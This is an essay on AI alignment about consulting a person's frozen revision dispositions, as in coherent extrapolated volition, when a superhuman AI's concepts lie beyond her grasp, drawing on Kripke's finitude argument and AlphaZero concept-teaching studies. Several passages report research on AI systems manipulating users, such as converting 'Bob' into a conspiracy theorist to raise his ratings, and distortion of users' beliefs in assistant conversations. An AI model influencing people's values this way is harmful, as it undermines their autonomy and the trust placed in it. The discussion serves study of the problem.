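# Consulting a person's revision dispositions about concepts the person cannot understand

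## What it means to consult a person's disposition to revise

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. In one family of proposals, the AI would work out what a person would want after learning more and thinking longer, and pursue that instead of what she says she wants today. To do this, it needs some record of how she changes her mind, and that record can cover only what she is able to understand. An AI more capable than any human may describe the world in concepts that she lacks and perhaps could never acquire. It is then unclear whether the record contains any answer about what she would want. Few authors discuss this problem directly. The most closely related work is alignment writing about idealized wishes and the philosophical debate on dispositions and rule-following.

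Suppose Nadia reads a plan to move a village off a flood plain and judges it kind to the people it affects. She would withdraw that judgment if she learned that the plan involves deceiving them, for example by promising a return that nobody intends. Her readiness to withdraw it is a *revision disposition*, which is how a person would change a judgment after taking in a given piece of information, argument or experience. Nadia has this disposition now, even if she never hears of any deception, much as a glass on a shelf is already fragile.

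A *frozen disposition* is a person's revision disposition at one moment, recorded so that someone can consult it later. A *frozen verdict* records only the judgment itself. The difference matters when the AI learns something new. If it discovers the deception, it can use Nadia's frozen disposition to find that she would take back the word "kind", whereas her frozen verdict would still be "kind". In symbols, the verdict is a single value *j*, and the disposition is a function *d* that takes a judgment *j* and an input *i* and returns the revised judgment *d*(*j*, *i*). The *input* is whatever the AI presents for her to consider.

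Nobody could write that function out as a list, so the AI would consult a *modeled person*, a representation of Nadia that responds as she would. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined an AI working from a complete readout of someone's brain state or from an approximate model of the mind. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to make such a goal precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. According to the summary in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, he takes a mathematical model of one human brain, specifies an environment in which that brain reflects on the good for centuries, and makes the AI's goal whatever utility function (a scoring of possible worlds) the brain comes up with. The definition can be exact even if nobody can carry out the computation, just as "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2 to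 the power 100" names a definite number that is very hard to find. Christiano did not think the proposal was an adequate solution to controlling AI. He claimed only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously end terribly.

### Why freeze a disposition

Relying only on people's current verdicts preserves their mistakes. Yudkowsky noted that people still alive when he wrote remembered segregated buses in America, and he wondered which normal practices of the present would horrify people later, such as, perhaps, keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, illustrates the worry with ancient Greeks who must program a superintelligence. If they entered their values directly, they would tell it to pursue glorious deaths in battle.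 But Greeks clever enough to notice that people sometimes change their minds could do better by describing which changes count as improvements, such as those that come from learning facts or weighing more arguments.

The problem with waiting ten years and asking Nadia again is that the AI will have spent those years influencing her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model in which the AI's actions can change a person's cognitive state, θ, and with it the reward function $R_\theta$ by which the person rates what the AI does. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the AI shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

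Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, where each rating comes from Bob as he is at that moment. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time and +100 each later time. Over any stretch longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him and keep showing him more. Now suppose the AI uses Bob's initial ratings throughout, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$. If he starts out as his ordinary self, the AI leaves him alone, which seems right. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one, and if he drifts back to his ordinary self by chance, it converts him again. This problem, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in", is another form of the frozen verdict's fault.

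Evidence that assistants already influence people in this way is recent and indirect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe form, a potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They could mostly measure only potential, because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user's values, but they did find users who had sent messages drafted by the AI and later disowned them. Users rated the flagged conversations more favorably than the baseline, as one would expect if ratings given in the moment are a poor guard against influence.

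*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Using a person's disposition to revise, frozen at a given moment, as the standard seems to meet both requirements. The standard doesn't shift when the AI influences the living person, and it still allows for learning because it includes what she would conclude from facts she has not met. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* comes closest to this idea. On its account, what is right for a person at a given moment is a fixed quantity, the result of extending her decision-making at that moment toward more knowledge, more arguments and better self-understanding. A pill that made her think murder right would therefore change what she wanted without making murder right. In the article, the person's own standards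 for good argument are supposed to separate valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a rotating spiral of pixels that hacks the brain of whoever looks at it.

Freezing does not solve everything. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI that serves a changing person, and they find flaws in all of them. They classify Yudkowsky's proposal as "privileged reward", in which one chosen reward function is used to evaluate everything. Somebody has to choose that function, and this is a moral decision that cannot be derived from the formalism. The AI may also still have reason to change the living person. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into a state where he rejects it.

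The date of the recording matters too. If someone recorded Bob's disposition after he had heard the conspiracy theories, it might include a tendency to dismiss the facts that would correct him.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known goal of this type is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. A person's "volition" here is what she wants after correcting for her errors. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, which he would choose if he knew. Humanity's CEV is what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. "Coherent" means that the AI should act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point,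 which could be replaced entirely if people, so extrapolated, would favor a better procedure.

The later wording on Arbital is more demanding. A superintelligence built on CEV would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge along with better self-control. (Whether greater knowledge and speed are enough to produce an answer is a question about how to specify an enhanced person.)

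Alignment researchers still discuss CEV, usually to explain how their views differ from it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) also replaces present preferences with an idealized target, but objects that CEV still judges correctness by what humanity would want, so nothing is settled until someone solves the whole extrapolation problem. The difficulty with Nadia's record is part of that unsolved problem, and it starts with the phrase "everything the AI knew".

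The phrase causes no trouble in Fred's case. The AI knows that the diamond is in box B, and Fred has the concepts of a diamond and a box, so one sentence can tell him what the AI knows. But the rest of what a superintelligence knows may not be expressible in sentences that Fred, or anyone, could understand.

### When the AI's concepts are not the person's

An *ontology*, as AI researchers use the word, is the set of concepts a mind uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent's ontology changes. His example is an agent that is taught classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its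 new description of the world may not include them. This description is more accurate, but the agent cannot use it to tell how well it is meeting its goal. De Blanc calls this problem an *ontological crisis*. The original goal may not be well defined in the new ontology, and the agent must resolve that before it can plan.

People go through something similar. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild preferences that made sense only within the old view. De Blanc thought researchers should study how humans reinterpret their values in such cases, as a guide for machines. His own remedy maps the states of the new ontology back to those of the old one, which is relevant to whether anyone can extend a person's disposition without changing the person.

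He also makes a more relevant point in passing, that a programmer who assigns values to states of the world by hand has to understand the ontology in which those states appear. Programmers will normally understand an ontology they designed, but they may not understand one that the agent has learned from experience.

Consulting a frozen disposition puts Nadia in the programmer's position. De Blanc does not discuss this case, and the step from his agent to a modeled person is an inference. His agent must carry one goal from an old ontology to a new one. When an AI consults Nadia's record, the two ontologies belong to different minds. She makes and revises her judgments in terms like *kind*, *deceive* and *promise*, while the AI's knowledge is in whatever terms it has found useful for prediction. Asking what she would want if she knew what the AI knows means asking how she would respond to inputs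 in the AI's ontology, but the record contains her responses to inputs in her own.

Yudkowsky described a related problem with the output of extrapolation. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At long distance, she would find the wish "blankly incomprehensible". Nadia's difficulty is with the input, so it arises before there is any extrapolated wish to explain.

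### Property Z

Suppose the AI has examined the resettlement plan and found no deception. It reports that the plan has a property that no human can understand, which it labels Z. Would Nadia still call the plan kind if she took Z into account?

Any illustration of Z would be of the wrong sort. Thomas Hofweber (2018) examines whether minds like ours might be unable in principle to represent some aspect of reality. He sets aside the everyday sense in which words fail us, as when someone is too happy to say how happy. In work published by Oxford University Press (2017), he calls a fact that humans cannot represent in thought or language "ineffable", and points out that if there are such facts, nobody can give an example of one. Completing the sentence "the fact that … is ineffable for us" would require stating the fact, which would mean it was not ineffable.

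Z must remain a letter because a describable concept, such as a subtle pattern in how the move would affect friendships over fifty years, would be an *unfamiliar concept*, one that Nadia lacks but could acquire with her present abilities. Many concepts are unfamiliar to Yudkowsky's Fred in this sense. In a second example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. He still would not want anyone to build a machine that tiled the solar system with paperclips, and he could say so after a few years of teaching. Z is by stipulation a *concept beyond capacity*, one that Nadia could not acquire, however well anyone taught her, without a change in her abilities. Whether any such concepts exist is an open question, but the example supposes that at least one does and that it bears on a plan somebody has to approve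 or reject.

The placeholder has a cost. Nothing in the letter shows whether Z resembles deception, which would change Nadia's mind, or resembles the color of the paper on which someone printed the plan, which would not. Intuitions about whether Z "sounds" unkind are therefore worthless, and any argument about the case has to rest on what her disposition is and how far it reaches. To get an answer from it, or to establish that it holds none, takes several steps:

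1. Find where Nadia's disposition stops, which means finding the inputs for which it gives no revised judgment.
2. Test whether teaching could bring Z within her reach after all, since an AI that calls a concept beyond her may only have explained it badly.
3. Look for an *extension*, a rule that agrees with her disposition wherever it is defined and also gives answers elsewhere, while leaving Nadia herself as she is.
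4. Failing that, specify an *enhancement*, a change to the modeled person's cognitive abilities as opposed to new information or more time.
5. Judge whether the enhanced Nadia answers from her original disposition, which is *preservation*, or from a new one, which is *replacement*.
6. Decide what the AI should do about the plan if no answer exists.

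## Finding where the disposition gives no answer

Mathematicians call a function *partial* if it has values for some inputs and none for others. Division, for example, gives 3 for 6 ÷ 2 but has no value for 6 ÷ 0, which is different from having the value 0. If there are concepts Nadia cannot understand, her revision disposition, the function *d*(*j*, *i*), is partial, and an AI that consults it needs to know for which inputs it has no value.

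Suppose the AI could tell her only seven things about the resettlement plan, which she now judges kind. She understands four of them. The other three mention properties she cannot understand: Z and two more, labeled Y and X.

| Input | Nadia's revised judgment |
|---|---|
| The plan involves deceiving the villagers | not kind |
| Most villagers voted for the move | kind |
| Old people will lose the neighbors who look after them | not kind |
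| Someone printed the plan on blue paper | kind |
| The plan has property Z | no value |
| The plan has property Y | no value |
| The plan has property X | no value |

The entry for blue paper means that Nadia would take in the fact and keep her judgment. The blank for Z means that her disposition gives no answer, so an AI that reads it as "no change" and keeps calling the plan kind has made up an answer for her.

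We can measure how much the blanks leave open by counting the rules that fit Nadia's dispositions. A complete rule gives a verdict of "kind" or "not kind" on each of the seven inputs. If it agrees with Nadia wherever she has a disposition, its verdicts on the first four inputs are fixed, but it can give either verdict on each of the other three, so there are 2³ = 8 such rules. One rule treats Z, Y and X as irrelevant, like the blue paper. Another treats each of them as a reason to withdraw the word "kind". With *n* inputs she can't understand, there are 2ⁿ such rules, or 1,048,576 when *n* is twenty. This number doesn't depend on how many inputs she does understand, so recording a thousand more of her reactions to ordinary facts would still leave eight rules.

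If anything, eight is too low. Allowing "unsure" as a third verdict gives 3³ = 27 rules. Nadia can also learn several facts at once. Seven inputs can form 2⁷ = 128 combinations (counting the empty one), and only 16 of these contain nothing she can't understand. Her disposition gives no verdict on the other 112, so even with just two possible verdicts there are 2¹¹² ways to complete the rule, or about 5 × 10³³.

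On the other hand, the count assumes that Nadia's answer to one input puts no limit on her answers to others. If she would call a plan unkind whenever it involves deceit, whatever else is true of it, that settles half of the 112 blank combinations, though not Z on its own. But "whatever else", as she uses it, may not cover things she cannot conceive of.

### Addition and quaddition

The best-studied example of a disposition that runs out comes from arithmetic. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means addition by "+". Suppose Nadia has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic then suggests that by "+" she has always meant another function, *quaddition*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* writes as

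$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, she should have answered 5. Kripke agreed that the suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact about Nadia ought to refute it. Her past calculations cannot, because all of them are correct as both addition and quaddition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the skeptic does not question Nadia's memory or ability to calculate, and gives Nadia access to all the facts about her mind and behavior that might bear on the question.

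The natural reply is to look also at what Nadia would have said. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have answered 125, so she was never disposed to quadd. On this view, called *dispositionalism*, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum.

That rules out quaddition as first defined, so Kripke redefined it. The new function gives the same answer as addition for every pair of numbers small enough for Nadia to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for all larger ones. Some numbers are so long that she would die before the questioner finished reading them out, so she is not disposed to answer with either the sum or 5. Everything she has said or would say therefore fits both functions, which is Kripke's *finitude problem*.

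The philosopher Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls numbers that a person cannot take in or process "inaccessible". A function is "quus-like" if it matches addition up to some inaccessible number and departs from it after that, and there are infinitely many such functions. Better notation does not remove the problem. Exponents let Nadia write some enormous numbers in a second, but there would still be a largest number she could compute with, and she would have to define exponents using symbols whose meaning was already settled. The argument then goes as follows:

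1. Take a question about a sum that involves an inaccessible number. If Nadia means addition, the correct answer is some number *p*. If she means a certain quus-like function, it is a different number, *p*\*.
2. If her dispositions settle what she means, they must favor one of these answers.
3. She has no disposition, concerning this number, that distinguishes *p* from *p*\*.
4. So her dispositions do not settle what she means.

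Kripke sometimes said that the totality of a person's dispositions is finite. Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, corrects the wording, because what matters is that the dispositions cover only a finite segment of the addition function. The philosopher Simon Blackburn had objected that even a glass has infinitely many dispositions to break, but infinitely many dispositions can still leave most of a function uncovered.

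Step 3 is the important one for an AI consulting Nadia's record, and it is much less controversial than the conclusions philosophers draw from it. Kripke's skeptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by anything, and Boghossian concludes that if naturalistic facts alone fix what people mean, then what they mean is indeterminate. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument*, an undated paper, disputes both conclusions. It proposes that Nadia can mean addition without getting impossible sums right, as long as she answers correctly for the numbers she can grasp and addition is the simplest function that fits those answers. That may be right about meaning, but it does not challenge step 3, because the proposal doesn't require her to have dispositions about the larger numbers. The AI still lacks what it wanted, which was Nadia's answer at one of the blanks rather than an account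 of what she means by "kind".

One reply to Kripke is especially relevant to Nadia because it appeals to revision. The philosopher Scott Soames suggested that what a person means might also depend on her dispositions to check and revise her work. Boghossian allows that these might help to weed out mistakes. If Nadia blurts out 115 but would correct it to 125 on checking, there is reason to treat 125 as her answer. Guardo doubts even this, since some people never withdraw their wrong answers and others would withdraw right ones. But Boghossian argues that where a person has no disposition to answer, she has no disposition to revise an answer either, so with inaccessible numbers Nadia has nothing to check. Even a frozen disposition therefore gives no answer about what she cannot understand.

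### Whether the answer is missing or only hidden

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, the finitude problem is that dispositions about inaccessible numbers do not exist, not that they exist where nobody can discover them. An AI that finds no verdict on Z in Nadia's dispositions would therefore not find one by looking harder. Even with a complete readout of her brain, like the one Yudkowsky imagined, it would know everything about how she responds to things, which Kripke's skeptic grants from the start, and still find no verdict.

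Boghossian borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer that makes this easier to accept. A photographer waves an arm and tells someone, "Stand over there!" Obeying doesn't require staying behind any exact line. It would be odd to suppose that the photographer had such a line in mind and merely can't report it, since nothing in his psychology could have picked out one line over another a millimeter away. Some philosophers do accept hidden boundaries of this kind for vague words. Timothy Williamson holds that a word such as "bald" has an exact boundary that nobody knows. On this view, Nadia's word "kind" would already either cover Z or exclude it. But Williamson also holds that a person's psychology, perhaps together with her relations to her surroundings, fixes what her words apply to. Schiffer objected that nothing in these seems precise enough to fix an exact boundary, and Boghossian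 considers the criticism legitimate. The objection looks at least as good for Z, where there isn't even a rough gesture to interpret.

Some dispositions are hidden. A fragile glass packed in foam may survive a fall, yet it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* the disposition. C. B. Martin and John Heil used similar cases to argue against Kripke that Nadia's inability to produce an answer to a gigantic sum doesn't show that she lacks the disposition to answer. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird replied, in an argument that Boghossian endorses, that in the standard cases the interference comes from outside the object, as the foam does, whereas Nadia is stopped by the limits of her own cognitive powers.

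When Nadia seems to have no opinion, the AI can check by changing her circumstances while holding her abilities fixed. If she has no opinion on a long report at two in the morning with a headache, but has one after a night's sleep, then she already had the disposition and the headache was masking it. Boghossian accepts this kind of idealization, to a person who is sober, rested and in a quiet room. Giving her a larger brain would change her abilities, and Kripke thought nobody could know what she would say then. The disposition gives no answer only where she would still have no opinion however her circumstances changed.

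### Responding to the words

An obvious objection is that *d* has a value for every input, because a person always responds in some way. If the AI tells Nadia that the plan has property Z, she might frown, say she'll go along with whatever the AI thinks, or guess. A good enough model of her would predict which.

Guardo's discussion of sums suggests what is wrong here. A person asked to add two numbers too large to grasp may be disposed to shrug. If the correct answer were whatever she was disposed to do, a shrug would be the correct answer to the sum, which is absurd because she has responded without adding anything.

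The same distinction can be drawn for Nadia with two more functions. Let *r*(*w*) be what she does on hearing a sentence *w*. This function has a value for every sentence, as the objection says. Let *u*(*w*) be what she takes the sentence to tell her. When she revises her judgment in light of what a sentence says, the functions fit together:

$$r(w) = d(j, u(w))$$

When she hears that the plan involves deceiving the villagers, she understands this and withdraws the word "kind". When she hears that the plan has property Z, she understands only that it has some property that she cannot understand and that the AI thought worth mentioning (*t*). She may have a definite disposition about *t*, and the AI can record it. But *d*(kind, *t*) is not *d*(kind, Z), because *t* does not include what Z is.

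If she frowns, for example, she may be following a policy of not approving of things she can't understand. That policy is a fact about her values, and it could matter a great deal to what the AI does next. But her frown isn't evidence about Z in particular, because she would also frown at a property as irrelevant as the color of the paper. The AI would learn even less if she were guessing.

Deferring is harder to dismiss, because people often revise their judgments sensibly on the word of someone who knows more. Suppose Nadia would withdraw "kind" if the AI told her that Z makes the plan unkind. The AI came to her to find out whether Z makes the plan unkind by her standards, but her answer depends on what it tells her. Boghossian considers a similar move for sums, in which a person comes to mean addition by deferring to God, who can add any two numbers. He notes the odd result that only people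 with the correct religion would mean addition. Deferring to human experts does not help with inaccessible numbers, because those numbers are inaccessible to the experts too. The AI's expertise on Z does not extend to Nadia's verdict about Z, because no such verdict exists.

The signs below could help an AI tell whether a person is responding to the words or to what they mean. These signs follow from how *r*, *u* and *d* are related, not from experimental results.

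The simplest test is to change the wording. If two sentences tell Nadia the same thing, she should give the same verdict. For deception she mostly will, whether the AI says that the villagers will be "deceived" or "lied to". But if she still approves when told that the plan "has property Z", and withdraws her approval when told that it is "tainted by Z", she was responding to the word "tainted".

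The speaker's confidence is a subtler test because confidence is often good evidence. If the speaker hesitantly reports that the villagers will be deceived, Nadia may doubt it. But she can still judge whether the plan would be kind if they were deceived, and her judgment should not depend on how sure the speaker sounds. With Z, she has little to go on except how the speaker talks about it. Even when she takes for granted that the plan has Z, she will probably suppose that Z is bad if the AI mentions it gravely, and that it doesn't matter if the AI mentions it in passing.

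The AI can also replace Z with Y. If Nadia's response never changes, however different the two properties are, she is not registering the difference between them. The same is true if she objects equally to a plan with Z and a plan without it. The AI can also ask her what would fix the plan. She could say that a deceptive plan would be fixed by telling the villagers the truth, but for Z she could only ask the AI to remove it.

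None of these tests is decisive alone. Wording sways people even on subjects they understand well, so the AI would have to measure how much Nadia's verdicts drift on the four familiar inputs and look for a clearly larger drift on the others. Steady answers can also mislead, because someone who rejects everything she can't understand will give the same answer in every wording and tone of voice. Only swapping the properties would expose this. Understanding also comes in degrees. If the AI tells Nadia that the plan will increase the variance of household incomes, she may partly understand, and her verdicts may be partly steady. The edge of a disposition is probably blurred, and in that region the AI should trust her answers less the more they change with the phrasing.

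Someone could still ask why the shrug or the frown should count as the end of the disposition and not as part of it. The same question arises for machines, as in an example from Edward Stabler (1987) that Boghossian discusses. A plain wire carries electrical pulses from one end to the other. If *i* pulses go in, *i* pulses come out, so the wire seems to compute the function that returns every number unchanged. Now suppose it fails after the fifty-seventh pulse. One can say that it was computing that function and broke, or that it computes a function that returns every number below 58 unchanged and gives 0 for the rest, and is working perfectly. Which description is right depends on how the designer meant the wire to work, not on the wire itself.

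Nobody designed Nadia, and Boghossian doubts that evolution could fill the role of a designer, because what people do with numbers they can never reach would not have affected natural selection. For addition, this leaves a real puzzle about where the function ends. But the AI only needs to determine whether Nadia's response carries information about Z, and a response that stays the same when Z changes carries none, whatever her brain's function is.

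### From sums to values

Kripke and Boghossian were writing about what fixes the meaning of a symbol, and they do not extend their argument to what a person values. Boghossian leaves open whether the argument works even for ordinary words like "dog", although he thinks finitude is a problem there too, since "dog" has to apply to every possible dog and to nothing else. Boghossian (1989), quoted in *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument*, similarly says that nobody has a disposition to apply "horse" to horses so distant, or so far in the past, that contact with them is impossible. But Nadia would know what to call one of those horses if it were standing in front of her, whereas she could not recognize Z even if it were present in a plan on her desk. Two differences between sums and values might also affect whether the argument carries over.

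One reply is that large sums only need more steps of a kind Nadia already takes. To add two forty-digit numbers, she adds a column, carries, and moves to the next column, as she does with two-digit numbers. Martin and Heil build their main reply to Kripke on this. In their view, Nadia's mastery of addition is already "ready to go" for numbers she cannot yet hold in mind, and it would need no supplement if she later became able to hold them. Boghossian explains the idea using a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a tape to write on, a head that reads and writes, and a table of rules for what to do next. The table alone determines which function the machine computes. A longer tape lets the machine handle larger numbers without any change to the table, so perhaps all of Nadia's limits are like the limits of a short tape. Jared Warren (2020) offers a related solution, in which, according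 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the disposition to add is a composite of many single dispositions.

Some gaps in Nadia's record exist only because she lacks time. A plan to resettle ten million villages, each described in words she knows, would take her more than a lifetime to read, but for each village she would do what she does now. The centuries of reflection in Christiano's proposal would help with that sort of gap, but not with Z, which she could not grasp by taking any number of the steps she can already take. In Turing's terms, she would need new rules in the table. Boghossian finds the tape-and-table idea appealing for arithmetic, but he wonders what the tape and the table could be for a concept like "water" or "ought", and "kind" is much more like "ought" than like "plus".

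Nadia cannot use a general procedure, such as asking whether a plan hurts anyone and withdrawing her approval if it does, if Z is a way of hurting people that she cannot conceive of. The procedure requires her to recognize the hurt first.

So the most attractive reply to the finitude problem is not available for Z, and the case for a gap is stronger there than in arithmetic. Boghossian thinks the reply fails even for sums, because the procedure a mechanism follows is as open to quus-like reinterpretation as the function a person means, and because the part of the brain that houses the procedure will also wear out eventually. If he is right, Nadia's record has gaps in both cases, and the only difference is that the right continuation looks obvious for addition but not for kindness.

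The other difference is that a sum has a correct answer that does not depend on Nadia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which 125 is correct. It is arithmetically correct because it is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anybody thinks. Whether it is also the right reply to Nadia's question depends on which function she means by "+". Inaccessible numbers have sums too, so once everyone agrees that she means addition, a large enough computer could calculate the missing answers without consulting her again. Questions about values may have no correct answer that is independent of the person in this way.

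*A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* describes a contrast drawn by the philosopher Mark Johnston. Whether a tile is square does not depend on how it looks to anyone, so normal observers in good light could be wrong about its shape, though they are usually right. For color, Johnston proposes that the verdicts of normal observers in normal conditions determine which things are red.

If kindness is like squareness, there is a fact about whether Z makes the plan unkind, and Nadia's disposition only partly tracks such facts. An AI could try to find the fact another way, but it would then be following morality, as best it could discover it, rather than Nadia's disposition. If kindness is like redness, with Nadia as the observer whose verdicts count, there is no fact where she has no verdict. All eight complete rules fit her equally well, unless something else favors one of them, such as David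 Lewis's idea that some functions are more natural than others. Letting a whole community set the standard instead would make little difference. The paper favors a view like that for words such as "horse", where it leaves the decision to the relevant experts, but if Z is beyond every human being's capacity, the experts have no verdict about it either.

Whether *d* has a value at Z depends on Nadia, not on the nature of kindness, so the gap exists on either view. The views differ on what happens when an AI fills the gap badly. If the AI enters the wrong number for an inaccessible sum, another machine could catch the error. But if kindness is like redness and the AI enters "kind" for Z, there is no error to catch, and the AI has given Nadia a value she did not have.

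## Testing whether a concept is beyond the person or only unfamiliar

Nadia has no verdict about Z, but this may be only because nobody has taught her the concept. A two-year-old has no opinion on whether it is fair to give her brother seven crackers and her six, but in a few years she will have a strong one. Giving Nadia new abilities would be needlessly drastic if lessons were enough, so the AI should first find out whether lessons would work.

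The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers which of an advanced AI's concepts people are likely to find strange. There may be no better way to recognize dogs and tables than by the features people already use, so an AI that has learned to recognize them in the human way would probably keep doing so. New concepts are more likely in physics, mathematics and specialized areas that people have not yet thought about. The essay compares such an AI to a modern physicist who brings electronics to the year 500 and tries to explain how they work. The physicist would probably fail, but people with much the same brains now learn about circuits at school, so the failure would show only how much the listeners had to learn first.

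### Four ways to lack a concept

In the easiest case, the AI can simply teach Nadia the concept. If she doesn't know what variance is, a tutor can explain it in an afternoon, and she can then say whether a plan that increases the variance of household incomes is kind. (Whether the lessons also alter how she revises her judgments is a separate question.)

Sometimes a person can use a concept without grasping it, because other people do grasp it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because experts could tell them apart. In a 1979 example from Tyler Burge, a man believes his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, since arthritis affects only joints, but his belief is still about arthritis because his community fixes what the word means. The psychologist Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin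 of Concepts*, agrees that people use concepts without knowing anything that would let them identify what those concepts cover.

Suppose the resettlement plan would house the villagers on soil contaminated with dioxin. Nadia could not identify dioxin, but chemists tell her that it causes cancer, and she stops calling the plan kind. She changed her mind because of the cancer, so she would say the same thing if the AI replaced "dioxin" with a nonsense word and still told her that it causes cancer. The AI can handle Z this way only if Z matters entirely because of effects she understands. Many people object to deception even when it has no further effects. If Z also matters in itself, borrowing the word from someone who understands it does not help her.

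Or she may be able to grasp the concept only in parts. Imagine that the plan is a contract with ten thousand clauses, each of which she understands. One says that anyone absent for a year loses the right to their house. Another, hundreds of pages later, keeps the villagers away for thirteen months while the builders work. Nadia might accept either clause alone, but together they take people's homes. She would see this at once if someone put the two side by side, although there are almost 50 million pairs to check. If the harm depended on how all ten thousand clauses worked together, no pair would reveal it, and her verdicts on the clauses would not add up to a verdict on the contract. (One response is to divide the work among many copies of her, which belongs with ways of extending her disposition.)

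Finally, the concept may be beyond Nadia's capacity, and she needs enhancement only if it is. She starts out equally puzzled in every case, so to find out which one applies, the AI has to try to teach her.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

The closest thing to a real test used chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many familiar human concepts in its neural network, although AlphaZero had not trained on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They published the finished study in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

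AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had considered, and searched for a direction *v* in which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ describes the position at step *t* of the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ describes the position at the same step of the worse line, and *T* is the number of steps. Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the sizes of *v*'s entries, keeps *v* simple by setting most of them to zero. Each such *v* was a candidate concept. (For plans whose purpose is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.)

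Each candidate then had to pass two filters. The first tested whether another AI could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the full version in positions that called for the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if the researchers could reconstruct *v* more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

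The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept, and tried to find the best move. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without an explanation or a name for the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the lesson and which came after.

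| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move and developed a bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which drew a pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour leaves the Black king exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally considered a bad trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The researchers had trouble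 saying exactly what the puzzles had in common, so an AI that cannot put Z into words might still be able to teach it with examples.

The statistical evidence for improvement is weaker than reported. Schut and colleagues give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of eleven puzzles. With those results, the standard error cannot be below about 0.32 if it is calculated across the thirteen concepts in the usual way, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, but it comes from only four people.

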